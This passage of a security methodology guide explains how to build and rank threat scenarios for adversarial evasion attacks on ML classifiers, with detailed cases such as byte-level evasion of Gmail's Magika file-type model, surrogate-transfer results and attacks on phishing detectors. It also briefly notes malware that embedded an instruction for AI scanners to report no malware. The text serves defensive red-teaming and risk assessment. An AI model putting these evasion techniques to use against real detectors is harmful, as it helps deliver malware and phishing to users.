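Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also offer more fine-grained terms for the third step. An attacker may be able to read all of an asset, read part of it, infer its properties from its behaviour, or only observe that something is using it. They may change it freely, change it within limits, influence it through something else, or add to it without being able to read it. For example, someone who emails an infected file changes the model's input within limits, because the file has to keep working, and influences the model's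 output through that input.

In the fourth step, the team strikes out every level of access that differs from the attacker's. Some of those levels require less than the attacker has, and the fifth step corrects for this. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues use a similar rule. They record an attack under the weakest capability that makes it possible, and a vulnerability together with all the weaker capabilities it implies. They note that an attacker with a stronger capability may still have to adapt the technique. In their table of implied capabilities, they deliberately assume that anyone who can change an asset freely can also read it. This isn't true of every system, but where it is false, the team gets an unnecessary scenario rather than missing a real one.

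### A template

A scenario needs eight fields, and the matrix supplies only some of them.

| Field | What to write | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker** | Who they are, and their skills and resources | System |
| **Access** | What they know about the model and how they learned it | Both |
| **Component** | The model they attack and its place in the system | System |
| **Change** | What they alter in the input | Matrix |
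| **Must be preserved** | What the altered input still has to do | Both |
| **Effect** | What the system does wrong and what the attacker gains | System |
| **Evidence** | Tested or inferred, with the result and the target | Matrix |
| **Defeated if** | Facts that would make the attack fail | Both |

The last field gives the team something to check. If nobody can name a fact that would defeat a scenario, the scenario is probably too vague to test.

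### Gmail's file-type model

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, attacked Gmail's malware detection with Google's permission and then helped to fix it. They describe three stages:

1. A fast scan looks for signatures, which are patterns found in known malware.
2. File-type classifiers decide what kind of file it is and send it to a suitable scanner. One of these classifiers is a neural network called Magika.
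3. A scanner that specialises in that type, such as PDFs or Windows programs, looks for malware that the first scan missed.

The division saves time, because running the most advanced scanners on every attachment would be too slow and expensive. In the talk *How AI helps keeping Gmail inboxes malware free*, Google's Bursztein (2023) adds that Gmail uses several scanners, a decision engine that uses their results and, when needed, sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running suspicious files.

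| Component | What an outsider can learn | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Signature scan** | It looks for known patterns, so new malware can pass | Quick blocking of known malware |
| **Magika** | Everything, because Google published the code and weights | The choice of scanner |
| **Specialised scanners** | Whether Gmail delivers a file | Detection of new malware |

Magika is the weak point because it is the only component in the table that an attacker can download and study, and because a file it misidentifies does not reach the scanner most likely to detect it. Its developers had warned that they had not designed it to withstand attacks. Google used it anyway because it identified many file types better than the older rules did, and reported that 11% more files reached specialised document scanners as a result.

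Published weights help an attacker only if the product also uses them. Nasr and colleagues guessed that Gmail did, and confirmed it by sending several files through the service. In the ATLAS entry for this situation, Acquire Public AI Artifacts (AML.T0002), MITRE notes that attackers can craft adversarial data directly from public parts of a production model.

With the target fixed, the team can use the 30-cell table that crosses access with kind of change.

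| Step | Reason | Cells left |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | Five levels of access and six kinds of change | 30 |
| **Strike four kinds of change** | Shifting every byte slightly would break the file; patches, transformations and physical objects concern images or sensors | 10 |
| **Strike four levels of access** | The attacker has the parameters | 2 |
| **Restore three levels of access** | Anyone with the parameters can compute scores and labels, or do without them | 8 |

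The "no replies, with training data" level stays out because Google's training data is private and the parameters don't provide it. This omission matters little, since an attacker who has the model doesn't need to train a surrogate.

The eight cells are in two columns, "discrete" and "no original". The "no original" column would hold malware written from scratch to mislead Magika. Nasr and colleagues concede that this might be easier than altering finished malware, but they assume the attacker does the latter, because writing malware and fooling a model take different skills. A scenario for the "no original" column is therefore inferred, while the one below has been tested.

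| Field | Scenario with public weights |
|---|---|
| **Attacker** | A criminal who sends malware by email and can adapt published attack methods |
| **Access** | Magika's parameters, from the public release |
| **Component** | Magika, which helps to choose the scanner |
| **Change** | A few altered bytes in an attachment |
| **Must be preserved** | The file opens in the right program and still does its harm |
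| **Effect** | The file goes to the wrong scanner, and Gmail delivers malware to the victim |
| **Evidence** | Tested on Magika with many files, and on the whole of Gmail with one PDF |
| **Defeated if** | Gmail's model differs from the public one; the file's extension decides the scanner; another scanner or a sandbox detects the malware |

### What the Gmail attack achieved

Nasr and colleagues began with 1,130 files, ten for each of the 113 types that Magika recognised. When they ignored whether the altered files still worked, changing five bytes made Magika misidentify the file 90% of the time. They then tested seven common formats, including PDF, Word and ZIP, allowing only changes that kept the file valid. Reaching 90% then took 13 bytes, and every attempt succeeded when there was no limit on the number of bytes. The two tests used different mixtures of files, so the increase from five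 to 13 is only a rough measure of how many more bytes an attacker must change to keep a file working.

Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of any file, so changing 13 bytes alters about 0.8% of what it reads, even in a file of several megabytes. Malware authors have no reason to keep their changes small, so Nasr and colleagues use the number of changed bytes only to gauge how hard the attack is and to compare defences.

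The 90% is a success rate against Magika, not Gmail. Against Gmail's full pipeline, they report a single malicious PDF that reached a second account of their own. They had to pick a PDF that popular antivirus scanners missed and get it past older file-type tools as well as Magika. They also had to remove or alter the file's extension, because Gmail blocks files ending in .exe and appears to send files ending in .pdf to the PDF scanner whatever Magika reports. The file opened without its extension on Ubuntu 22, but a victim using another operating system might have had to be persuaded to restore the extension.

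### The same system with secret weights

Suppose Google keeps the weights secret but leaves Magika's architecture and training code public. The attacker loses the parameters and also the scores, because Gmail doesn't display them. They can still email a file to themselves and see whether it arrives. That reply comes from the whole pipeline, so it contains less information than Magika's own label, but it is enough to keep the "labels" row. The row for attackers with no replies and no training data also stays, so the matrix has two rows and two columns, or four cells instead of eight.

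The most direct scenario now has an attacker who trains surrogates on files from public sources:

| Field | What changes when the weights are secret |
|---|---|
| **Attacker** | Also needs the computing power to train surrogates |
| **Access** | No replies, without training data; architecture and training code known |
| **Evidence** | Tested in transfer, with results that depend on the number of surrogates |
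| **Defeated if** | The secret model responds differently enough from the surrogates |

Nasr and colleagues tested this attacker against several secret versions of Magika.

| Secret version | Result for the attacker |
|---|---|
| **Retrained from a different random start** | 35% success with 10 bytes and one surrogate; close to the direct attack with many |
| **Reads different parts of the file** | Above 90% with enough surrogates, in tests with up to 4,096 |
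| **Adversarial training** | Near-certain success after changing more bytes than the training allowed for |
| **Scrambles its input with a secret key** | 20% success with 50 bytes and 512 surrogates |

Secrecy alone therefore gives weak protection. Adversarial training also lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary files, from 99% to 97% when the training covered changes of 10 bytes and to below 90% when it covered changes of 15 bytes.

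The last defence scrambles the model's input with one round of AES, a standard cipher. A surrogate trained with a different key learns from differently scrambled data, so attacks prepared on it transfer poorly. More rounds would scramble the data more thoroughly but make it harder for Magika to recognise file types. One round adds less than a microsecond per file, and Google has deployed the defence in Gmail.

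The defence doesn't remove the "labels" row. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with a large enough budget can still get past it by searching directly against the target. The team must establish separately whether Gmail would allow that many attempts. One of the earlier tests belongs in the same row, because the attacker used the target's answers to work out which parts of the file it read.

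The transfer results may somewhat overstate the attacker's success. The threat model assumes the attacker has data similar to Google's but not the same data. However, the surrogates, as described in the experiments, differ from the target only in their random initialization and the order of the training data. A coder should enter "same distribution" in the data field and note that the surrogate and target training data may overlap.

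The scenario should also state the number of surrogates. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues define a "transfer-only" attacker as one who has no access to the target and prepares each attack on a single surrogate. Under that definition, the team would record a rate of 35% at 10 bytes for the retrained Magika and miss the much higher rates that come from training more surrogates.

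### DUMB and its eight cases

The attacker in this scenario knows Magika's architecture, but many attackers know less about their target. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) lists the ways a surrogate can differ from its target. DUMB stands for dataset sources, model architecture and balance, which is the share of each class in the training data. Each can match or differ, so there are eight cases.

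| Case | Data source | Architecture | Class balance | Model pairs per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C1** | Same | Same | Same | 24 |
| **C2** | Same | Same | Different | 72 |
| **C3** | Same | Different | Same | 48 |
| **C4** | Same | Different | Different | 144 |
| **C5** | Different | Same | Same | 24 |
| **C6** | Different | Same | Different | 72 |
| **C7** | Different | Different | Same | 48 |
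| **C8** | Different | Different | Different | 144 |

To test the cases, they chose three tasks with two classes each: bicycles and motorbikes, cats and dogs, and men and women. They collected one set of images per task from Bing and another from Google, then trained three architectures on each set at four class balances, from 50/50 to 20/80, for 24 models per task and 72 in all. They used every model as a surrogate against every model for the same task, with seven published attacks. They also tested six simple edits, such as blurring, for a total of 12,960 tests.

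What mattered most was whether the surrogate and target had the same architecture, since the published attacks mostly worked when they did and almost always failed when they didn't. The best of these attacks, TI-FGSM, was the only one designed to transfer. Alecci and colleagues also compared simple edits with published attacks 336 times in each task. The simple edit did better in 79 to 101 of these comparisons, depending on the task, mostly in the four cases with different architectures. A scenario for an attacker who knows little about the target should therefore include crude changes such as a black square over part of the image.

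Class balance affected which errors were easy to cause. With TI-FGSM on the men-and-women task, images from the rarer class were easier to get misclassified than images from the common one. Alecci and colleagues consider this a warning for security systems, where malware or hate speech is often the rare class, though they did not test such a system.

Alecci and colleagues treat C1 as the white-box case, and in their tests each C1 pair is one model attacking itself. But the definition also covers an attacker who trains a separate copy with the same data source, architecture and balance. In the Gmail study, having a separate copy of Magika instead of its weights reduced success at 10 bytes from at least 90% to 35%. A builder who uses the eight cases should therefore split C1 into these two cases.

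Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025) repeated the design with defended targets in *DUMB and DUMBer*. They trained models without adversarial training and with nine kinds of it, which gave 240 targets per task and about 130,000 evaluations. In 20.53% of the assessments, the attack worked better against the defended model than against the ordinary one.

They single out C4 and C8, with 32.00% and 28.70%, as the cases with the highest failure rates. These figures are shares of all the failures, however, and C4 and C8 contain half of the model pairs to begin with. Dividing each case's share of the failures by its share of the pairs, then multiplying by 20.53%, gives for C4

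(32.00 / 25) × 20.53% ≈ 26%

The same calculation gives roughly 24% to 27% for all four cases with different architectures, and 8% to 12% for the four with the same architecture. Differences in data and balance have much less effect. Most of the failures were also minor in practice, because 72.53% of them involved attacks that had succeeded less than 20% of the time before the defence.

A different architecture isn't always such an obstacle. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, tested five deepfake detectors with an L∞ budget of 9/255. PGD succeeded 99.6% of the time on the model used to prepare the attack and 89.8% on detectors with other architectures. Their cases C5 and C7, with success rates of 65.1% and 66.7%, are not comparable with the original ones, because all five detectors had the same training data and only the test images came from a different collection.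 The results therefore don't support their conclusion that attackers don't need the defender's kind of data.

The three properties also leave out how the surrogate was trained. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks from adversarially trained surrogates transferred better than attacks from ordinary ones in a test with 2,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 16/255. Djilani and colleagues found the opposite for GHOST on an undefended target at 4/255. Until someone explains the difference, a scenario should include the surrogate's training and the budget.

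The defender and the attacker each know only one side of any comparison. Alecci and colleagues point out that attackers usually can't tell which case they are in. The team can therefore write one scenario for the closest surrogate an outsider could plausibly build and another for a surrogate that differs in every respect.

### What image papers would have missed

All three DUMB studies concern images, like most research on evasion. A matrix built only from image papers would have helped with part of the Gmail case, because its "parameters" row would have been full of successful attacks, and that is enough reason to worry about a model with public weights.

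But its "discrete" column would have been nearly empty. Bytes in a file are more like words than pixels, and Nasr and colleagues adapted their attack from greedy coordinate gradient, which was designed for language models. Image papers also don't cover which changes would break a PDF. The team could have entered an inferred record for files, but it would have had no success rate and a blank under "must be preserved". DUMB's results would not have filled the gap, because Alecci and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to tasks with more than two classes, and Magika has 113 classes.

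Malware papers would have given the team the constraints on files, and the PDF attack by Biggio and colleagues already fits the cell for parameters and discrete changes. But these papers would probably have led the team to the wrong component, because most describe attacks on malware detectors, and Magika doesn't detect malware. Magika is in the scenario because the data-flow diagram has an arrow from it to the scanners.

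### Common faults

Some scenarios merely restate a cell, such as "an attacker with white-box access makes discrete changes to a file to evade the classifier". This would fit any company with a file classifier. It doesn't identify the attacker, the source of their access or what the classifier's answer controls, so nobody can decide whether to act on it. Google's engineers can check a more specific scenario, in which the attacker gets white-box access from Magika's public release and Magika's answer determines which scanner examines the file.

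Other scenarios leave out what the attacker gains. "An attacker makes Magika mistake a PDF for a text file" describes a real error, but if the file keeps its .pdf extension, it still appears to go to the PDF scanner, and the attacker has gained nothing. Stating the gain also prompts the team to look for easier ways to get it. Nasr and colleagues say the usual explanation for why criminals so rarely use gradient attacks on real systems is that easier ways exist. If a criminal can deliver the same malware by sending a link instead of an attachment, the scenario may deserve less attention, which the team decides during scoring.

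The third fault is to consider only the model and not the system around it. Ponte and colleagues criticise research on malware detection for testing models in isolation, and built a three-stage Windows detector to show what this misses. The first stage checks signatures, the second uses a model to examine the file without running it, and the third uses another model to examine the file's behaviour in a sandbox. The second stage passes files that score below a lower threshold, blocks those that score above an upper one and sends the rest to the sandbox.

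Suppose the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.8 and a malicious file scores 0.9. If an attacker reduces the score to 0.1, the file passes without reaching the sandbox. If they reduce it only to 0.4, the file gets a closer examination, which may well detect it but takes several seconds instead of a fraction of one. Ponte and colleagues found that better-informed attackers evaded their system more often and also slowed it down. A test of the middle model alone, with a single cut-off at 0.5, would count both files as successful evasions.

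## Ranking and testing the scenarios

Even a small product can yield dozens of scenarios, and testing one of them on a whole system can take weeks. To decide where to start, a team can compare scenarios on five points:

- access: the least an attacker must know or obtain
- effort: working time, computing, queries, accounts and equipment
- gain: what the attacker gets
- damage: what the system's owner, its users or bystanders lose
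- evidence: whether anyone has carried out the attack, and on what system

Gain and damage need separate entries because gain affects how likely anyone is to try an attack, while damage determines how much it matters if they succeed. A vandal who hides a stop sign may gain nothing and still cause a fatal crash. Gain and damage were closer in the ID.me fraud, where the perpetrator filed at least 180 false claims and received at least $3.4 million (MITRE ATLAS, 2026).

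### Estimating effort

Papers usually give the cost of a query attack as a number of queries. A team can convert this into time if it knows the limits on its own service. Suppose an attack takes 10,000 queries and each account may make 500 a day:

10,000 ÷ 500 = 20 account-days

At 500 queries per account per day, 10,000 queries would take one account 20 days or 20 accounts one day. The team then adds the cost of opening the accounts and considers whether anyone would notice 20 new customers sending nearly identical files. The total also depends on whether the attacker must repeat the queries for each file. If each file needs 10,000 queries and the attacker wants 50 working files, the total is 1,000 account-days.

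Query counts leave out the attacker's own work. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, analysed a 2021 competition in which contestants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. The detectors returned a phishing probability for each page. Four teams achieved a perfect score, and three of them worked in very different ways:

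| Place | Queries | Account-days at 500 queries a day | Work involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 320 | 0.6 | Two people, who finished on day 42 |
| **Third** | 608 | 1.2 | One person, who finished on day 12 |
| **Fourth** | 9,982 | 20 | Automated, probably with little human work |

The winners used the fewest queries but may have spent up to 84 person-days, compared with at most 12 for the third-placed contestant. The 84-day figure is probably too high, because the winners waited to see how their rivals did. The fourth team's method could take the least work on a service without query limits and the most time on one with strict limits. An effort estimate should therefore list person-days and account-days separately.

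### Why multiplying scores misleads

Many teams score likelihood and damage from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. These scores are ordinal, meaning they only put things in order. A 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, and multiplying is only valid if it is. The invented figures below show what can go wrong.

| Scenario | Likelihood score | Damage score | Product | Expected loss per year |
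|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gradient attack with stolen weights** | 2 (10% a year) | 5 ($5 million) | 10 | $500,000 |
| **Blurred logo on a phishing page** | 4 (60% a year) | 3 ($100,000) | 12 | $60,000 |

Ranking the scenarios by the product puts the blurred logo first, although the expected loss from the stolen weights is more than eight times as large. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected in 2008 that risk matrices can misrank risks in this way.

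A team with figures this good can rank the scenarios by expected loss and doesn't need scores. Most teams don't have such figures, and a simpler method is to compare the scenarios in pairs. One scenario ranks above another if it is at least as worrying on all five points and more worrying on at least one. This is the same idea as dominance between levels of access.

| Scenario | Access | Effort | Gain | Damage | Evidence |
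|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Blurred logo** | None | 1 day | Passwords from one campaign | $100,000 | Used by real attackers |
| **Label-only query attack** | Labels | 10 days and 20 account-days | Passwords from one campaign | $100,000 | Tested on other systems |
| **Gradient attack with stolen weights** | Parameters | 60 days, plus the theft | Passwords from many campaigns | $5 million | Inferred |

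The blurred logo ranks above the query attack because it is easier and better documented and leads to the same gain and damage. The team cannot rank either one against the attack with stolen weights, which would do far more damage but is harder and has no record of use. The team has to settle that case by discussion and should write down its reason, because a colleague can challenge a reason more easily than a score of 10 or 12.

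### Whether real attackers compute gradients

The evidence column causes the most disagreement. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers rarely compute gradients, because easier methods work. They searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports, and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". In slides for a talk on their paper, Apruzzese adds that they found no incident stemming from adversarial examples or gradients.

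They then examined the logs of a commercial phishing detector. The 100 suspicious pages that Vassilev and colleagues cite come from this work. The attackers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 of the pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped the image on 20 and left out the company's name on 16.

Facebook's defences against spam suggest why elaborate attacks may not pay. A post has to get through four layers:

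1. Automation: is a script or bot making the request?
2. Access: did the user obtain the account legitimately?
3. Activity: does the account behave like a normal user's, for example in how fast it acts?
4. Application: does the post contain forbidden content?

The image and text classifiers that researchers usually attack are in the fourth layer. The first layer blocks rapid, repeated queries, so an attacker may never get the replies that a query attack needs. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer stopped them, and the same post may get different responses each time.

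Specialists in network intrusion detection make a similar case. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, point out that the detector is one of the best-protected parts of a network, so anyone who can read its parameters has already defeated the network's defences and hardly needs an adversarial example. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) adds that earlier reviews ignored how detectors change over time. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) repeated that there was no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. It also promotes a low-overhead alternative to the usual defences, and that alternative looks more attractive if gradient attacks are unlikely.

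The phishing logs don't establish whether attackers use gradient attacks, because Apruzzese and colleagues looked only at pages about which the detector was uncertain. A gradient attack that pushed the score far enough would make the detector confidently wrong, so the page would not have entered their sample. They also concede that nobody can prove from a page alone how the attacker made it.

The lack of public reports is weak evidence too. A company may not notice an evasion, may not know how the attacker managed it, and has little reason to publish it. If each gradient attack had a 2% chance of leading to a public report, the chance of no reports after 50 attacks would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

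### Attacks on production systems

Optimised attacks do work on some production systems. Gmail delivered a malicious PDF that Nasr and colleagues had altered with the help of gradients, although 28 of 30 transfer tests on commercial cars failed. MITRE ATLAS lists several other exercises:

- Proofpoint's email filter left its scores in the headers of messages. Researchers collected the scores, trained a copy of the model and used the copy to write malicious emails that got past the real filter.
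- Kaspersky's researchers attacked one of the company's own malware detectors through a surrogate. They learned which features it used by taking apart the software on the user's computer, and most of their altered files evaded the detector.
- Microsoft's red team, a group that attacks the company's systems to test them, entered the network through a valid account. It copied a model with its training data and prepared adversarial examples offline.

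The Microsoft exercise partly supports the sceptics, because the team had to get into the network before it could use gradients. The attack on Gmail needed no break-in, since Google had published the weights. Proofpoint's case shows that an attacker may have more access than the owner intended.

Nasr and colleagues also reply to the claim about gradients. They suppose that an attacker who avoids gradients would run much the same search with randomly chosen changes. A scenario should therefore not depend on whether the attacker computes a gradient. A crude edit should rank above an optimised attack that achieves the same thing, but the optimised attack stays on the list wherever the access it needs is easy to get.

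### What access outsiders have

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who worked with AI, among other things, whether a third party could access the model, its inputs or its training data. They recruited participants through LinkedIn, Twitter, Slack groups and personal contacts, and used an anonymous questionnaire of 43 questions.

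Grosse and colleagues found that all six types of attack they studied, including evasion, are relevant in practice. Companies generally either let people query the model and see its outputs or allow neither, which supports the matrix's division between attackers who get replies and attackers who don't. The study also found that papers on black-box evasion assume more queries than attackers could usually make, so a team should check its own limits before copying a query count from a paper.

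They also found that real datasets often have fewer features than those used in research. This helps the attacker, because a model with fewer features takes fewer queries to attack. At two queries per feature, estimating a gradient takes 100 queries for a model with 50 features, far fewer than for an image model.

The survey relies on volunteers' accounts of their own projects, so their answers would omit a leak like Proofpoint's if they didn't know about it. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the real exposure may be larger than public access suggests.

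### When a robust model is worth its cost

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) reviews reported real-world attacks and finds limited evidence of them. One well-known case is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist messages. The users needed no machine learning, and the attack was poisoning rather than evasion because it changed what Tay learned.

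One way to rank attacks is to sort them into four groups. Realistic attacks have a reasonable chance of success, and unrealistic ones are unlikely without negligence. Impractical attacks require information that is hard for the attacker to get. Solvable attacks could happen, but a readily available measure would remove most of the risk without a robust model (one trained to resist adversarial examples). The solvable group is the most useful for ranking because a team can fix these problems without testing them first. Proofpoint, for example, could have removed the scores from its email headers.

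Raff and colleagues also calculate when a robust model is worth having. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model makes no more mistakes on attacks than on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

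z = A × p

With A = 95% and p = 1%, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so it needs at least 94.05%. Few robust models come that close to the ordinary version's accuracy. They also cost more to train, which this calculation leaves out.

The result changes a great deal if attacks cost more than ordinary errors. If an error caused by an attack costs k times as much, the break-even point becomes

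z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

For k = 10, the robust model can lose about 8.7 points of accuracy, so it needs only 86.3%. Raff and colleagues advise most companies against robust models but accept that the answer may differ where attacks are unusually costly, as with fraudulent loans that the bank can't recover. The calculation also requires p, which the dispute over real attackers leaves unknown.

### ATLAS's maturity labels

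MITRE added the maturity labels to ATLAS in September 2025. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) gives the definitions:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in research.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe a filter that uses these labels to help people prioritise threats. In the July 2026 release, the labels for preparing an evasion attack seem to support Apruzzese and colleagues:

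| Technique | Label | A case with this tag |
|---|---|---|
| **Manual Modification** | Realized | Altered logos on phishing pages |
| **White-Box Optimization** | Demonstrated | Microsoft's exercise with a copied model |
| **Black-Box Optimization** | Demonstrated | Microsoft's automated changes to an image |
| **Black-Box Transfer** | Demonstrated | Proofpoint; Kaspersky |

But the phishing incident in the first row comes from the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, so a team that cites both the paper and the "realized" label counts the same evidence twice. The incident also shows that an attack can be labeled "realized" without having succeeded. The altered logos fooled one model, but other parts of the detector flagged the pages.

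The labels have other weaknesses. Craft Adversarial Data, the parent of all four techniques, is labelled "realized", so a reader who doesn't open the sub-techniques could conclude that criminals use gradient attacks. MITRE's team optimised a patch on a surrogate model in an exercise on a face-identification service, but the case is tagged as white-box optimisation instead of transfer. Deepfake-Assisted Phishing is labelled only "feasible", although its description cites campaigns against real victims. The team should therefore read the entry instead of dropping a scenario because its label is low. ATLAS has also moved to monthly releases, so the team should note which release a label came from.

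### AI agents and the cost of an attack

Effort estimates become outdated when attackers get better tools, and AI agents can now write, run and debug much of the code for an attack. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said in 2022 that the expensive part for criminals is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious signature, not the optimisation. Building such a tool is software engineering, so if agents make it cheap, one of the main reasons to expect attackers to stick to simple tricks becomes weaker.

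Public cases provide only indirect evidence of this. In July 2025, Ukrainian authorities reported LAMEHUG, malware that queries a language model for commands to run on an infected computer. They attributed it to APT28, a Russian state-backed group. In June 2025, Check Point found a malware prototype containing a written instruction for AI malware scanners to report no malware, but the instruction didn't work on the models Check Point tried. MITRE ATLAS lists both as incidents. Both show attackers experimenting with language models, but neither involved an agent implementing a published evasion attack, so the size of the saving remains a guess.

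An agent reduces only some kinds of effort. In the label-only attack example, it might cut ten days of programming to one, but the 20 account-days would remain unless it also found a method that needed fewer queries. Agents can also make manual tricks easier by trying hundreds of blurred and cropped logos, but someone still has to print a sticker and put it on a road sign.

Attackers can also avoid the engineering by buying a finished tool. Criminals sold one called ProKYC, which makes fake identity documents and deepfake videos to defeat financial services' identity checks. A buyer needs only the money for the tool and an afternoon's work.

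A team can allow for this uncertainty by estimating effort twice, once for a skilled person and once for a person with an agent. If the scenarios rank differently under the two estimates, the lower estimate is safer. The team can also measure how much effort an agent saves by giving it the paper and a copy of the model in an isolated environment, then recording how long it takes to produce a working attack.

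### Testing a top scenario

A useful test gives the attacker in the scenario a fair chance. It uses the strongest attack that their access permits, adapts it to the system's defences, and runs it against the whole system within fixed limits. For the label-only attack on a phishing detector, it could go like this:

1. Set the limits before starting. Ten accounts with 500 queries a day each for 30 days give 150,000 queries, or 2,500 for each of 60 pages.
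2. Submit the unaltered pages and keep only those that the system blocks. A page that already gets through can't show that the attack works.
3. Try cheap edits first, such as blurring the logo, because real attackers would.
4. Run the strongest label-only attack, adapted to anything the attacker could know about the defence.
5. Record the decision of every component, as well as whether the page got through.
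6. Check that each successful page would still fool a person and collect their password.

The team should use test accounts and harmless copies of the pages, so that no customer receives a working attack.

It is hard to tell from papers which attack is strongest. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttackBench* that each new gradient attack beats its predecessors in its own paper, but the papers use different settings and different numbers of queries to the model. If the team compares several attacks, it should give each the same number of queries and similar time for tuning. The competition on phishing pages is a reason to record the testers' working hours too.

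Testers usually have the model's parameters even if the attacker in the scenario doesn't, so they can run a quick preliminary test with a gradient attack. If it succeeds, they still have to find out whether an attacker who sees only labels could do the same. If it fails, and it was a strong attack, a label-only attack will probably fail too, because anyone who has the parameters can also compute the labels.

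### What a failed attack shows

A failed attack may only show that the testers chose the wrong attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes defences that make standard gradient attacks fail without making the model much harder to fool. It examined nine defences accepted at the same leading conference, and adapted attacks got past seven of them. The testers should run their attack on an undefended copy of the model, and then on the defended model with no limit on the perturbation. If it fails in either case, the attack itself is probably faulty.

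The number of attempts also limits what a failure can show. If none of 60 pages gets through, the true success rate could still be almost 5%, because

(1 − 0.049)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05

which means that an attack with a 4.9% success rate would fail 60 times in a row about once in 20 tests. A much lower rate may be enough for a criminal who can submit pages cheaply. The calculation also assumes that the 60 pages resemble those a real attacker would use.

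When the system blocks a page, that result can hide a weakness in one of its parts. If the logo model missed 40 of the 60 pages and the account check stopped all 40, the scenario failed, but it would succeed for an attacker with a trusted account. The team should write up the trusted-account version as a new scenario.

One success shows that a scenario is possible, as the single PDF did for Gmail, but not how often it would work. When the team marks the record "tested", it should enter the limits beside the outcome. An entry such as "0 of 60 pages, 2,500 label queries per page, adapted to the logo model" shows the next tester what remains to be tried.

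## Keeping the matrix current

A test result applies to one version of a system and to the attacks known when the team ran the test. Researchers keep publishing new attacks and the owner keeps changing the system, so someone has to maintain the matrix, mostly by reading papers.

### About 244 papers a month

The researcher Nicholas Carlini kept a public list of papers on adversarial examples until September 2025, when it had 13,697 entries. Waseda University in Japan continues the list, and by 1 September 2026 it had added 2,806 papers posted since 15 September 2025. Over those eleven and a half months, that is

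2,806 ÷ 11.5 ≈ 244 papers a month

At 20 minutes each, coding them all would take about 81 hours a month, or half a full-time job. The count for August 2026 was 226, so there is no sign that the load is growing quickly.

Many of these papers don't belong in an evasion matrix. Judging by the titles, about eight of the 20 highest-scoring papers from August present an evasion attack, and most of the others concern defences or benchmarks. If that share holds for the whole month and screening an abstract takes two minutes, screening takes about 8 hours and coding the remaining 98 papers about 33, for a total of 41 hours. The true total is probably lower, because papers on poisoning and on language models' safeguards are more common further down the list. A team protecting one system can also skip papers on components it doesn't use.

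### What the filter misses

According to Waseda University's *New pages*, software collects papers from the preprint server arXiv every week, and a classifier trained on Carlini's entries selects the relevant ones. The classifier works in two steps:

1. A method called TF-IDF gives each word in a text a number, which is high if the word is frequent in that text but rare in others. "Perturbation" might get a high number, while "the" gets almost zero.
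2. Logistic regression multiplies each number by a weight learned in training, adds the results and converts the sum into a score from 0% to 100%.

The list includes every paper that scores at least 40%. The classifier had an AUC of 0.998 on entries held back from training, so a randomly chosen relevant paper scored higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one 99.8% of the time. The AUC doesn't measure how many relevant papers score below 40%, or how well the classifier handles terms that became common after September 2025.

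A high score also means only that a paper resembles Carlini's entries. In August, a defence against poisoning scored 94%, while *SegPAR*, an evasion attack on segmentation models that needs only the model's decisions, scored 56%. A similar attack described in less typical terms could easily miss the cut-off.

The filter covers only arXiv, so it misses incidents such as the ID.me fraud. The builder should also read new ATLAS cases and, as in the original search, check the list against the references of a recent survey.

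### Four kinds of change

Most new attacks only add a record to an existing cell. An attack fits an existing cell if every axis already has a value that describes it without stretching that value's definition. *OASIS*, another paper on the August list, presents a text attack that needs only the target's labels. It belongs under "labels" and "discrete", and no other record has to change.

An axis needs a new value if its question makes sense for an attack but none of the answers fits. *GENADA*, also from August, attacks models that analyse time series, such as sensor readings, and the target axis has no value for these. Adding one would enlarge the grid from 150 cells to 5 × 6 × 6 = 180, and the coder would have to look for older records that someone had forced into the nearest value. New technology doesn't always require a new value. Several August papers attack vision-language-action models,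 which control robots. These models receive images with text, which the target axis already covers, so only the component field needs a new entry.

The matrix may need a new axis if two attacks share a cell but need different responses, and no field records the difference. MITRE had a similar problem in ATLAS, which listed techniques known only from research beside techniques that criminals had used. It added maturity labels in release 5.0.0 to distinguish them. This kind of change takes the most work because every old record needs a value. At five minutes each, 300 records would take 25 hours. It is safer to add the property as a field, as MITRE did, and make it an axis only if readers constantly filter by it.

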